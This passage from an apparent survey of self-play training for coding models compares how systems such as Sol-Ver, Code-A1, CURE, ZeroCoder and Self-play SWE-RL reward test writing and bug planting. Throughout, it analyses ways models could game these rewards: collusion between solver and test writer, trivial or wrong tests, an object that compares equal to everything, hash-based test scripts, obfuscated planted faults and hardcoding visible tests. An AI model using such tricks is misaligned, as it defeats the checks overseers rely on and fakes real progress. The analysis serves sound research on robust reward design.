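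A similar problem arises when a question has more than one correct answer, because the evidence test checks that an answer fits the question but not that it is the only one that does. Suppose the proposer asks "Which English castle did Edwin Lutyens work on?" Lutyens worked on both Castle Drogo and Lindisfarne Castle, but the proposer's documents may point only to Castle Drogo. In an example run from Lu and colleagues, the proposer's search for Lutyens and the castle returned three passages, all about Castle Drogo. If all five solver attempts answer Lindisfarne, the checker marks them all wrong and the proposer earns 1, the highest possible reward. Under the reward from Absolute Zero, it would earn nothing.

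Some questions contain clues that let the solver skip searches the proposer intended. In its question about Castle Drogo, the proposer asked for a 20th-century castle in Devon, England, designed by the architect who helped to create the garden at Hestercombe House. It meant the solver to search for the garden, then the architect, then the castle. But one of the proposer's own passages describes Castle Drogo as the last castle built in England, so "20th-century castle in Devon" is probably enough to find it with one search. The rules catch only questions that contain the answer itself.

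The reward limits the most obvious giveaways, since a question that every attempt solves earns nothing, but it doesn't depend on how the solver found the answer. *SearchMaster* (2026) criticises a related system for the same flaw. That system's proposer also earns more when the solver fails more often, and the solve rate doesn't show whether a question needs more than a shallow lookup. A question can be hard because it takes three searches or because its only useful search term is obscure.

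## Writing code and its tests together

SPICE and Search Self-Play take their answer keys from outside the model. In programming, the answer key is usually a set of tests that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. Good tests take people a long time to write, so several research groups have trained models to write the tests as well as the code.

Absolute Zero doesn't need such tests, because it asks what a given program returns, and running the program in Python gives the answer. When the task is to write a function from an English description, running the function doesn't show whether it does what the description asks. Someone has to decide the right output for each input. The solver writes the code and the test writer writes the tests, but one network often plays both roles and so judges its own code.

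### Two bad tests for a sorting function

Suppose the task is to write `sort_list`, a function that puts a list of numbers in order.

- Too weak. `assert len(sort_list([3, 1, 2])) == 3`
  This test checks only the length of the result, so a function that returns its list unchanged passes.
- Wrong expected value. `assert sort_list([2, 1, 1]) == [1, 2]`
  The right result is `[1, 1, 2]`. A correct function fails, and a function that drops repeated numbers passes.

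The kind of bad test that a test writer learns to produce depends on what earns it a reward.

| The test writer earns a reward when | Does the weak test earn it? | Does the wrong expected value earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| the solver's code passes | yes, with almost any code | only if the code makes the same mistake |
| the solver's code fails | almost never | yes, even if the code is correct |
| the code passes some tests in a set and fails others | only alongside a test that the code fails | yes, if the code passes another test |
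| correct code passes and wrong code fails | no | no |

The last rule is clearly the best, but it requires knowing which programs are correct, and tests are the usual way to find out.

### Sol-Ver: keeping the pairs that agree

In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduced Sol-Ver, which accepts code and tests when they agree with each other. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for every role. The model wrote 103,280 programming problems, drawing ideas from snippets of open-source code. For each problem, it then wrote several solutions and, separately, a set of tests. It chose the test inputs first, worked out each one's expected output several times, and kept the most common result.

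If at least one solution passes every test, Sol-Ver treats that solution and the tests as correct. In the first round, only 45% of the problems produced such a pair. The model first trains by imitating these pairs, then by direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. The rejected answers are solutions that failed the accepted tests and expected outputs that lost the vote.

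After three rounds, both skills had improved on two benchmarks: MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest problems.

| Measure | MBPP before | MBPP after | LiveCodeBench before | LiveCodeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 38.6% | 41.0% | 18.2% | 27.2% |
| Expected outputs that were correct | 42.7% | 51.8% | 20.1% | 41.5% |
| Known wrong programs that passed the tests | 12.8% | 9.6% | 20.8% | 18.6% |

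Most of the gain in problems solved came in the first round. When Lin and colleagues accepted solutions that passed only some of the tests, they had twice as many training pairs, but the MBPP score fell to 36.0%, below the untrained model's. Requiring a pass rate above 75% worked about as well as requiring 100%.

Sol-Ver has two defences against weak tests. It picks tests with varied expected outputs, because a function that always returns `True` passes any set in which every answer is `True`. It also picks tests that together run as many branches of the solution as possible. Branch coverage can't detect missing code, though. The function that returns its list unchanged has only one path, so any test covers it completely.

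As with majority votes, agreement between a solution and its tests can't reveal a mistake they share. If a solution and most of the expected outputs wrongly drop repeated numbers, the pair passes the filter, and the preference step trains the model away from correct solutions.

The expected outputs were often wrong. In one example, the function converts seconds to whole minutes. For 3,781 seconds, the expected output was 3 in the first round's test, 61 in the second's, and 63, the correct answer, in the third's. Combining the tests from the first two rounds raised accuracy on MBPP only from 51.0% to 51.1%.

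Writing tests was harder for Llama than writing code. Before training, 38.6% of its MBPP programs were correct, but only 18.6% of its test sets were. Reasoning and voting raised the share of correct test sets to 31.4%. Lin and colleagues then used the improved tests to choose among several programs for each problem, but only 35.0% of the chosen programs were correct, which is worse than writing one program without testing it.

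### A reward for passing some tests but not all

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) use majority votes for arithmetic and algebra, as R-Zero does. For programming, the proposer writes a problem about a list of whole numbers and five test cases in the same reply, and nothing filters the tests before they are used. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests its code passes. The proposer's reward is 1 if the code passes some but not all of the tests, and 0 otherwise.

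The proposer gets no reward for five weak tests, because the code passes them all, but it gets the full reward for four sound tests and one with a wrong expected value, even if the code is correct. Suppose the solver always writes correct code. A proposer whose expected values are all correct then gets a reward of 0. If each of the five values instead has an 80% chance of being correct, the proposer's average reward is 0.67, so training favours the less accurate proposer.

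The solver also learns to write incorrect code. If the fifth test expects `[1, 2]` and the other four lists have no repeated numbers, a correct sorting function earns 0.8 and the function that drops repeats earns 1.

Training nevertheless improved the model. On 123 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B rose from 32.0% to 39.1%, or about nine more problems. Two Llama models gained about 3 and 16 percentage points. These figures may be too high, because Chen and colleagues report the best test score from each run's 100 steps. When the proposer was not trained, the Qwen model reached 34.3%, so about two thirds of its gain depended on training the proposer.

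The proposer's problems became more interesting during training. An early one was to square each number in a list, and by step 20 one was to find the longest stretch of a list without repeats. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the expected values were correct, and they acknowledge that the system has no safeguard to keep the questions reasonable.

### Should the test writer see the code?

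A test writer that can read the solver's code can write tests that target its mistakes. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) gives an example in which the solver must find every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without repeating a set. The solver's code forgot to skip repeated numbers in one place, yet it passed all the tests that came with the problem. After training, the test writer produced the list `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]` with a target of 0, for which the faulty code returns the same three numbers twice.

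The danger is that a test writer can also use the code to find tests that the code is sure to pass. For example, a sorting function that returns its list unchanged passes a test with an already sorted list. A test writer that sees only the problem can't do this, but it can't target a particular bug either, and its tests tend to be generic. In its printed prompts, at least, Sol-Ver shows the test writer the problem but not the solution.

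Wang and colleagues argue that a single model in both roles would exploit access to the code, because the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak tests. Their own reward formulas show what they mean. In the simplest case, the solver earns P, the share of the new tests that its code passes. The test writer earns

½V + ½(1 − P),

where V is the share of its tests that are valid. If all the tests are valid, the two rewards add up to 1 + P/2, which is highest when the code passes everything. A model trained on the total would do best with trivial tests.

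But this kind of training credits each set of tests only with the test writer's reward, which falls as P rises, and not with the total. Collusion would have to arise less directly. For example, training in one role changes how the shared network behaves in the other. The solver's code is also part of the test writer's prompt, so a comment such as "the input is always sorted" might lead to easier tests and a higher reward for the solver. Using two networks removes the first route but not the second, although opposed rewards should train the test writer to ignore such comments.

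Code-A1 uses two networks that start from the same model. The solver writes eight solutions, and the test writer reads each one and writes sets of five tests for it. The Mistake Book stores tests that earlier solutions failed, and half of the solver's reward then comes from these tests. This discourages the solver from reintroducing bugs it has already fixed.

Opposed rewards create the reverse problem, since the easiest way to make code fail is to write a test that expects a wrong answer. Code-A1 therefore needs a reference solution for every problem. It runs each test's input through the reference and discards inputs that cause an error or appear twice. If the expected value is wrong, Code-A1 replaces it with the reference's output, but still counts the test as invalid in V. This protects the solver from wrong expected values, but it limits training to problems that already have a solution.

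The table shows average scores on three coding benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The blind version uses one network for both roles and hides the code from the test writer.

| Model size | Before training | Trained on the dataset's tests | One network, blind test writer | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| 3B | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| 7B | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

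Code-A1 beat the blind version by 1.1, 1.5 and 0.3 points, so its advantage nearly disappeared in the largest model. Wang and colleagues describe the dataset's tests as written by people, but the tests come from KodCode, a dataset described as synthetic in its title. The comparison with those tests therefore doesn't show that Code-A1 matches human test writers.

Hiding the code from Code-A1's test writer lowered the 1.5B model's score from 57.0 to 55.0, slightly below the score of the single network with a blind test writer. The gain therefore came from seeing the code, not from splitting the roles. Removing the Mistake Book lowered the score to 55.8.

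Training depended heavily on the reference solutions. Even after training, only 37% of the 7B test writer's tests were correct on a separate benchmark. Other systems with opposed rewards also rely on references. *RM-RF* (2026) describes UTRL, in which one model learns to write tests that catch another model's bugs. A small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. UTRL uses reference programs during training, according to the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026).

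A reference solution doesn't stop the solver from exploiting the way the tests run. The script printed in the Code-A1 paper deletes the reference function before running the solver's code, presumably so that the code can't call it. The script then compares the solver's return value with the expected value in the same Python process. A function that returned a custom object defined to equal everything would pass every test. Wang and colleagues report no such case, but harder tests would not prevent this exploit.

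### Tests that must reject wrong programs

Other systems reward a test for distinguishing good code from bad, as in the last row of the first table. One example is CURE, described in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), a separate group from the one behind Code-A1. In CURE, a single network writes sixteen programs and sixteen tests for each problem. A program counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests that come with the problem.

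The solver's reward depends only on the trusted tests, so it gains nothing when the test writer produces weak tests. If every correct program passes a test, the test writer's reward is the number of wrong programs that the test rejects. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass.

Suppose ten of the sixteen sorting programs are correct, four return the list unchanged and two drop repeated numbers. The weak test on `[3, 1, 2]` rejects none of the wrong programs and earns 0. A test that correctly expects `[1, 1, 2]` from `[2, 1, 1]` rejects all six and earns 6. The test that expects `[1, 2]` from the same input rejects the correct programs and passes the two that drop repeated numbers, so it earns −2.

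This rule needs a sample that includes both correct and incorrect programs. If all sixteen are wrong, the sample has no correct program to expose a bad test, and a test that rejects everything looks perfect.

Wang and colleagues compared this with a simpler reward of 1 for any test that all the correct programs pass. The simpler reward gives the weak test the same score as the good one. After 100 steps with a 14B model, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests under the simpler reward and 36.5% under the full reward. They passed 14.7% and 9.1% of the incorrect tests, respectively.

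CURE's reward comes from an analysis of choosing the program that passes the most generated tests. Let p be the share of tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes an incorrect one. Adding more tests makes the choice more reliable if

p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b > 0.

The first term is how often a test favours the correct program over a wrong one, and the second is how often it favours the wrong one. With the measured rates, the condition holds under the full reward if more than about 13% of the tests are correct, and under the simpler reward if more than about 20% are.

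These thresholds are surprisingly low, but the analysis assumes that errors in different tests are independent. If the model has wrongly learned that sorting removes repeated numbers, many of its tests will contain that mistake, and adding more won't help. Such shared mistakes may be one reason why using Llama's tests to choose between programs led to worse choices in Sol-Ver, although nearly half of the tests were correct.

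CURE raised the share of correct tests by about 38 points on average across five benchmarks and two models, and the share of problems solved by 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues emphasise that it needs no reference code, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out that CURE still depends on trusted tests to label the programs.

A trained test writer can later replace trusted tests. When the 4B model from CURE wrote the tests for training a 14B solver, the solver improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. *ATGen* (2025) likewise trains a test writer through an adversarial game and then uses its tests to train a code model. Collusion is less of a concern here because the test writer no longer learns from the solver's results.

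### ZeroCoder: one model and no trusted tests

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the trusted tests too. For each problem, one network writes eight programs and, from the problem alone, eight tests. The system runs every program against every test, and a selection rule picks a group of programs that probably includes the correct ones. One such rule groups programs that pass and fail exactly the same tests, then chooses the group with the strongest agreement. The reward is 1 for each program in the chosen group and 0 for the rest.

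A test earns 1 if a program from the chosen group passes it. Fan and colleagues note that a test writer could earn this reward with `assert True`, which every program passes, so they added a bonus based on mutation testing. A tool creates altered copies of the chosen program, called mutants, by making small changes such as replacing `<` with `<=`. The bonus is the share of mutants that the test rejects, multiplied by a weight that rises from 1 to 1.5 during training. `assert True` still earns 1, but a test that also rejects half of the mutants earns between 1.5 and 1.75.

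As printed, the formula would also reward `assert False`. The chosen program fails this test, but so does every mutant, so the test would earn between 1 and 1.5. The real code probably gives no bonus to such tests. Wrong tests would normally reject most mutants, and 82% of the untrained 1.5B model's tests on LiveCodeBench were wrong, yet its mutation score there was only 3%.

Before training, Fan and colleagues also discard problems on which the programs and tests give too little information. They put the results in a grid, with a row for each program and a column for each test, and keep only problems whose grid has a rank of at least 2. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows, so it is 1 if every program passes every test. This filter kept between 990 and 1,396 of 5,000 problems, depending on the model.

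Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on four coding benchmarks rose from 34.7 to between 35.1 and 39.8, depending on the selection rule. When Fan and colleagues trained only the solver, using tests from a model not trained to write them, the score fell to 32.9, or to 31.1 if the tests stayed the same throughout training.

Fan and colleagues checked the programs chosen by the selection rules against official tests and found that the share of wrong ones fluctuated and sometimes rose. They call this selector drift, because a rule that suits the model at the start may not suit it later. Adjusting the rule before each training step, using ten problems with known solutions and tests, gave a score of 42.2.

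The mutation bonus makes tests strict but not necessarily correct. If the chosen program drops repeated numbers, it passes a test that expects `[1, 2]` from `[2, 1, 1]`, and that test probably rejects many of the program's mutants. The test could then earn a higher reward than `assert True`.

### Is there evidence of collusion?

Code-A1 doesn't test the strongest form of the claim, which concerns one network that reads its own code while writing the tests for it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on models that tamper with their rewards, and their single-network baseline hides the code from the test writer as a precaution. Testing the claim would require showing that test writer the code and counting how many trivial tests it wrote over time.

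Their experiments measured something close to collusion between two separate networks. They varied the weight on validity in the test writer's reward, which is normally one half. With all the weight on validity, the test writer earned nothing for finding bugs and settled on trivial tests. The solver's reward rose because the tests were easy, although it had learned less. Using separate networks was therefore not enough to stop both roles from scoring well without real problem solving. In the normal system, the half of the reward that sets the test writer against the solver prevented this.

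With no weight on validity, training became unstable and the tests got worse. A combined measure of correctness and bug-finding fell from 7.14 to 3.94 for the 1.5B model. Wrong expected values still didn't reach the solver, because the reference solution corrected them.

ZeroCoder reports the largest measured effect of removing a safeguard. Without the mutation bonus, the 7B model's average coding score dropped from 42.2 to 35.3, close to the untrained model's 34.7. Fan and colleagues suggest that the test writer fell back on trivial tests, which gave the solver little to learn from. The drop shows that the bonus mattered, but doesn't by itself establish that the two roles colluded.

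CURE's comparison of rewards measured weak tests, not collusion, because its solver earns nothing from weak tests. In *CoSPlay* (2026), a model improves its programs and tests together while answering a question, with no training, and guards against collusion with a step that breaks up "spurious" matches between the two.

Formal verification removes the tests. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), the proposer writes a precise specification, and a verifier accepts only code that provably meets it, so a wrong program can't pass by luck on a few chosen inputs. But the specification can still be too weak. If it requires only that the output be as long as the input, the verifier will accept a function that returns its input list unchanged.

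## Self-play SWE-RL: planting bugs and repairing them

Most of the safeguards in systems that write code and tests together need a program already known to be correct. A working software project provides one, along with human-written tests. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) use such projects in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One model breaks a project, removes some of the tests that would reveal the damage, and then tries to repair the project. The team, mostly from Meta, released the paper in December 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026.

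### Breaking a working project

The model has 32 billion parameters and plays both roles with the same weights. Each round starts from a Docker image, a packaged copy of a project with everything needed to run it. The system supplies no bug reports, test commands or information about the programming language. The proposer explores the project with a command line and an editor, works out how to run the tests, and submits five files:

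- `bug_inject.diff`, a patch (a list of lines to add and remove) that breaks the code
- `test_weaken.diff`, a patch that deletes or loosens tests that would catch the bug
- `test_files.txt`, a list of the test files used for grading
- `test_script.sh`, a script that runs those tests
- `test_parser.py`, a program that turns the script's output into a pass or fail for each test

Suppose an online shop's code takes 10% off orders of 200 or more. The proposer deletes the code for the discount in one patch, then uses a second patch to delete the test that expects an order of 200 to cost 180. The solver gets the broken project and the second patch in reverse, which would restore the test. Its prompt also includes instructions to fix the code, which fails this test.

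The solver is given tests instead of an English description of the bug. Wei and colleagues tried having the model write bug reports, but the reports copied the tests, contradicted themselves and became nearly identical. Using tests also avoids ambiguity like that in the two-trains example, because any code that passes them counts as a repair. A repair always exists, since the original code passed the tests.

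When a repair fails, the system can use the project as the solver left it for a new repair task. Wei and colleagues call the bug in this task a higher-order bug. They stop after one layer of these bugs to avoid repeating existing ones. Higher-order bugs resemble ordinary programming mistakes because the model made them while trying to write correct code.

### What each check blocks

A bug must pass seven admission checks before the solver sees it. Two further steps, in the last two rows, protect the repair stage.

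| Check or step | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Every listed test file exists in the original project, and the list includes every file the weakening patch changes | Test files invented by the proposer, and weakened tests that stay weak during grading |
| The parser turns raw output into a pass or fail for each test | Results that the system can't read |
| On the original code, the script reports more than a set number of passing tests | Grading with almost no tests, or with tests that already failed |
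| The bug patch changes at least a set number of files | Bugs confined to too few files |
| At least a set number of passing tests fail once the bug is in place | Patches that break nothing |
| Some failing tests pass again after the weakening patch | Weakening patches that hide nothing, which would tell the solver nothing about the bug |
| Putting back any one changed file makes at least one failing test pass | Harmless changes added to reach the minimum number of files |
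| The system restores the listed test files before grading | A solver that edits the tests instead of the code |
| The system deletes the git history, the record of earlier versions, before the solver starts | A solver that looks up the original code |

The tests must pass on the original code, so a wrong expected value can't enter the way it did in *Self-Questioning Language Models*. The requirement matters because language models are poor at writing repair tests. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which 61.9% of the tests they wrote were defective and rejected the reference repair.

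Because the check puts back one file at a time, it rejects some bugs in which every change matters. Suppose one file of the shop's code decides whether an order qualifies for the discount, another subtracts the money, and the proposer breaks both. Every affected test needs both repairs, so putting back either file alone leaves them all failing, and the check rejects the bug. Bugs whose parts depend on each other in this way are common in real software.

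The solver could still cheat despite these steps. It sees the tests in advance, so it could write code that returns 180 for an order of exactly 200 and ignores every other order. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this risk, say they did not observe it, and suggest keeping some tests hidden in future. Restoring the tests also covers only the files on the list, so if the list omits a helper file that the tests load, the solver could change that file.

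### The best solve rate for a proposer

The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The proposer's reward adapts the one from Absolute Zero:

- r = −1 if the bug fails an admission check
- r = −α if s = 0 or s = 1
- r = 1 − (1 + α)s if 0 < s < 1

Here α is 0.8, and s usually comes from eight repair attempts. The proposer receives a reward of 0.775 if one attempt succeeds and 0.1 if four do. If a bug is valid but no attempt repairs it, the proposer receives −0.8, only slightly more than for an invalid bug. Wei and colleagues keep this gap so that the proposer still learns something from valid bugs of the wrong difficulty.

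The reward seems to favour the lowest solve rate above zero, but a very hard bug will often defeat all eight attempts. For a valid bug, the reward is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by 1 + α, minus α. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the Absolute Zero reward averages (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, so the average here is

R(p) = 1 − (1 + α)p − (1 + α)(1 − p)⁸.

The slope of this curve is zero when 8(1 − p)⁷ = 1, which gives p ≈ 0.26.

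| True chance of repair per attempt | Chance that all eight fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 0.35 | 3% | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | almost 0% | −0.44 |

Wei and colleagues read a value of around 0.2 from their plot of the same function. Both figures are well below the 0.5 that *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* gives for this system.

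The best solve rate doesn't depend on α, so both systems reward the same difficulty most. α matters only relative to the −1 for invalid bugs. The best solve rate does fall as the number of attempts k increases. It is 1 − k^(−1/(k−1)), which is 0.37 for four attempts, 0.17 for sixteen and 0.06 for sixty-four. Allowing more attempts therefore also encourages the proposer to write harder bugs.

### How a proposer could win while the solver learns nothing

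Chess and Go players can improve by playing against themselves because a stronger opponent demands better play. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that planting and repairing bugs is different because a clever enough proposer can earn its best possible average reward from tasks that teach the solver nothing. The solver only has to pass those tasks about a quarter of the time, whatever it does.

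If the proposer can change the tests, it can write one that passes at random with the right probability. Running the test twice would often reveal this. Wei and colleagues describe a version that passes or fails the submitted code according to a hash of its text. Repeated runs on the same code give the same result, but eight different repairs still get eight unrelated results. One extra line in the test lets the original code pass.

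A proposer that can't change the tests can put the randomness into the program. It adds a function that sometimes returns a wrong answer, then obfuscates the project, rewriting the code so that it works as before but is almost impossible to read. If the solver can't find the faulty function, its best option is to leave the project alone. Wei and colleagues call such a proposer dominant, though they note that this isn't strictly correct, because the solver could still make things worse.

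A proposer with less freedom can keep setting harder tasks that test one narrow skill, which Wei and colleagues call a tunnel-vision proposer. Their example is long multiplication, where the proposer adds digits until the solver fails often enough. A proposer could also join several moderately hard tasks and require the solver to complete them all. If the solver repairs one kind of bug 80% of the time, it repairs six such bugs together 26% of the time. When it improves to 90%, it repairs thirteen together 25% of the time. The proposer's reward stays near its maximum while the solver practises the same repair in ever longer lists.

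### Which tricks the checks would stop

| Trick | Do the checks stop it? |
|---|---|
| A random or hash-based result in a test file | Yes, because grading restores the original test files |
| A random or hash-based result in the test script | No |
| A random fault in the program, with no obfuscation | Sometimes, and the solver can also remove it |
| Obfuscation of files that contain no bug | Usually, by putting back one file at a time |
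| Obfuscation of files that do contain a bug | No |
| One kind of bug in ever longer chains | No |

The test script is the weakest point, because the proposer writes it and it runs inside the project. The script could hash each code file and run the real tests only when every file matches either its original version or the proposer's buggy version. All seven admission checks would then succeed, including the one that restores one file at a time, because they only use those two versions of each file. For any other code, the script could use the hash to print a pass or a fail. The solver could then succeed by changing a comment, and a careful repair would be no more likely to succeed unless it matched the original text exactly. Rerunning the script wouldn't help, because it would print the same result.

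Randomness in the program can also defeat the check on individual files. Suppose a planted fault affects twenty tests, each of which fails independently 6.5% of the time, so that all twenty pass in 26% of runs. The proposer also obfuscates ten harmless files. When the system restores one of these files and reruns the tests, a test that failed before will probably pass, which makes the file look necessary to the fault. If one test failed in the first run, all ten files would pass the check about half the time. None of the seven checks repeats a run to detect this. The prompt asks the proposer to leave out unreliable tests, but this depends on the proposer complying.

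Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theory and don't report seeing any of them or inspecting the submitted scripts for such tricks. They point out that even a very capable proposer may not find them if it doesn't understand the game it is playing. Attempts to train for longer failed in a different way, ending in gibberish, which they attribute to some mixture of training settings, very long tasks, the base model and self-play itself.

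They recommend limiting self-play by basing the tasks on large and varied collections of real code and keeping the proposer close to the strategy in its instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the model keeps training on human language, because two copies of a model can communicate well in ways that people don't understand. In the appendix, they recommend stopping before the proposer has fully learned the game. This is hard to reconcile with the ambition in the paper's title and with the introduction, which cites AlphaZero, a system that surpassed people through extended self-play.

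### Gains on real software problems

Wei and colleagues trained for 150 steps, using 512 GPUs in a standard run. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems checked by people, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro, which are meant to be harder. Both benchmarks describe problems in English, although the solver had trained only on problems specified by tests. The self-play model's scores also stayed above those of a version trained on the same projects with bug reports and tests prepared by people.

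The standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 10.4-point gain. Flaws in the benchmarks are a bigger concern. OpenAI found many faulty items in both benchmarks in 2026, and in an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, an attacker found known-wrong patches that passed on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. Faulty items affect all the models, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the difference between self-play and training on human data. But a solver trained to satisfy visible tests might also get better at writing wrong code that passes weak ones, which would raise its scores without making it better at fixing bugs.

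How much the solver improved depended on the instructions given to the proposer. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the proposer made superficial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`, and the solver improved least. Asking it to delete large pieces of code worked better, because the solver had to work out what was missing. The solver improved most when trained on a mix of these deletions and bugs made by undoing past changes in the project's history, which brings back mistakes that programmers had fixed.

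The solve rate, in contrast, hardly mattered in the proposer's reward. In one variant, the proposer earned 1 for any bug that passed the admission checks and −1 for any other, regardless of how the solver did. The full reward did only slightly better, an advantage Wei and colleagues call largely negligible. They suggest that the proposer can learn little about what made a bug hard from a single noisy number.

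The formula supports this explanation. Between true solve rates of 0.20 and 0.35, the average reward varies by less than 0.06. But the reward for a single bug at the best solve rate has a standard deviation of about 0.44, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the solve rate. A proposer would need many similar bugs to learn which difficulty earns the highest reward. The same noise may have kept it from discovering the tricks in the appendix, since they also raise the reward only by changing the solve rate.

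Training both roles worked better than training either one alone. A version trained only to plant bugs got worse at solving problems. A version trained only to repair valid, solvable bugs saved from earlier self-play runs improved less than the full system. Wei and colleagues conclude that the changing supply of bugs matters. Planting bugs may also be useful practice in itself, because the model must find the tests and understand what each part of the code does.

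### Hard bugs that don't look real

These checks test whether a bug is genuine, but not whether it resembles the mistakes programmers make. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, using short Python functions and the 7B Qwen2.5-Coder model in both roles. The proposer may edit a correct program in any way that leaves it runnable but makes at least one test fail.

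The reward for planting a bug is 1 if between a quarter and three quarters of the repair attempts succeed, −0.2 if all or none do, and −1 if the bug is invalid. Each bug gets only four attempts, so any mix of successes and failures earns a reward of 1. The average reward is therefore highest, at 0.85, when the true solve rate is 0.5.

Choi and colleagues tested the solver on bugs from four sources in the same 127 tasks. Plain self-play first improved repair and then made it worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited, while the solver kept getting better at the proposer's own bugs. They call this distribution drift.

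Their remedy, anchored self-play, uses 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. Some of these replace the proposer's bugs in the solver's training. The proposer also gets a bonus when its edit resembles the reference edits. A separate model turns each edit into a vector, and the bonus depends on how close the edit is to its five nearest references, compared with the proposer's recent average.

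| Who wrote the bug | Fixed before training | Fixed after self-play | Fixed after anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People editing a model's code | 30.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The table doesn't show the decline, because plain self-play ends above the untrained model in every row. Choi and colleagues used 81 other tasks to choose which saved version of each model to test, and this would favour versions saved before the worst of the drift. In a separate comparison, plain self-play averaged only 20.9%, and its score on human-written bugs was 31.7% instead of 63.7%. Choi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

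Anchoring also helped least on bugs written by people, where realism seems to matter most. Its advantage over plain self-play there was 1.3 points, or one or two tasks out of 127, compared with 12.6 points on Qwen's own mistakes. About three quarters of the total advantage came from the two sets of model-written bugs. The reference bugs came from the same sources as the test bugs, so some of the gain may be practice on familiar types of mistake. When the references included only human-written bugs, the score on human-written bugs rose to 67.5%, but scores on the two model-written sets stayed near 11%. On DebugBench, an outside collection of bugs, anchored self-play scored 60.3% and plain self-play 58.7%.

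The two parts of the remedy worked much better together than separately. Mixing in reference bugs alone raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, the similarity bonus alone raised it to 30.9%, and both together raised it to 36.1%. Restricting the proposer to a fixed menu of small code changes left the solver below its untrained score on three of the four sources.

### Bugs that nobody meant to write

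Even the human-written bugs in that experiment were deliberate, because the researchers asked people to plant them. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared deliberate bugs with accidental ones in *BugPilot*. Their system isn't self-play, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the bugs for smaller models to learn from. In one version, they told Claude to introduce a subtle bug into a project. In the other, they asked it to add a new feature without breaking anything, and kept the result if an existing test then failed.

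The accidental bugs were harder and larger, involving changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate ones. Sonwane and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B on about 5,600 successful repairs from two existing collections, then added about 1,200 repairs from one source at a time.

| Source of the extra bugs | Share that Claude could fix | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
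| No extra bugs | – | 49.9% |
| Past code changes, undone | 63.5% | 50.7% |
| Small automatic changes and rewritten functions | 65.9% | 50.5% |
| Bugs that Claude planted on purpose | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| Bugs that Claude caused while adding features | 41.4% | 51.9% |

The deliberate bugs were harder than those in the existing collections but brought no improvement, which is good evidence that a low solve rate alone doesn't make a bug useful. The accidental bugs' 2.1-point advantage is less certain, because it amounts to about ten problems out of 500. In a smaller 14B model, the same training on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on them raised it to 42.2%.

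Sonwane and colleagues also found that the deliberate bugs clustered in a few categories, such as faulty bookkeeping and unintended changes to shared data. The prompt had suggested these kinds of bugs, so the lack of variety may come from the instructions as much as from the bugs being deliberate. For the accidental bugs, the tests check only that the old functions still work, so a solver could pass them by removing the new feature and learn little about how it should have been written.

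### When every repair attempt fails

Self-play SWE-RL penalises its proposer for any bug that all eight attempts fail to repair, including bugs that a stronger solver could repair. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 63 groups of four attempts by a 30B Qwen model to repair planted bugs. All four attempts failed in 47 groups, all four succeeded in 3, and only 13 had mixed results that a grouped method could learn from. A stronger model then made four attempts at each of the 47 failed tasks. It repaired 17 at least once, 9 of them at least twice.

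Their system therefore uses the second model, called the teacher, to judge whether a hard bug is worth keeping. If the solver always fails and the teacher succeeds at least twice in four attempts, the solver first trains by imitating the teacher's repairs. If the solver sometimes succeeds but the teacher succeeds more often, the solver trains by reinforcement learning. The proposer earns a reward of 1 for a bug in either group. This resembles PAIRED, where the antagonist's success shows that a maze can be solved. The rule also reduces the average reward for bugs whose repair depends on chance. If each attempt by either model had a 50% chance of success, the bug would qualify only about a third of the time.

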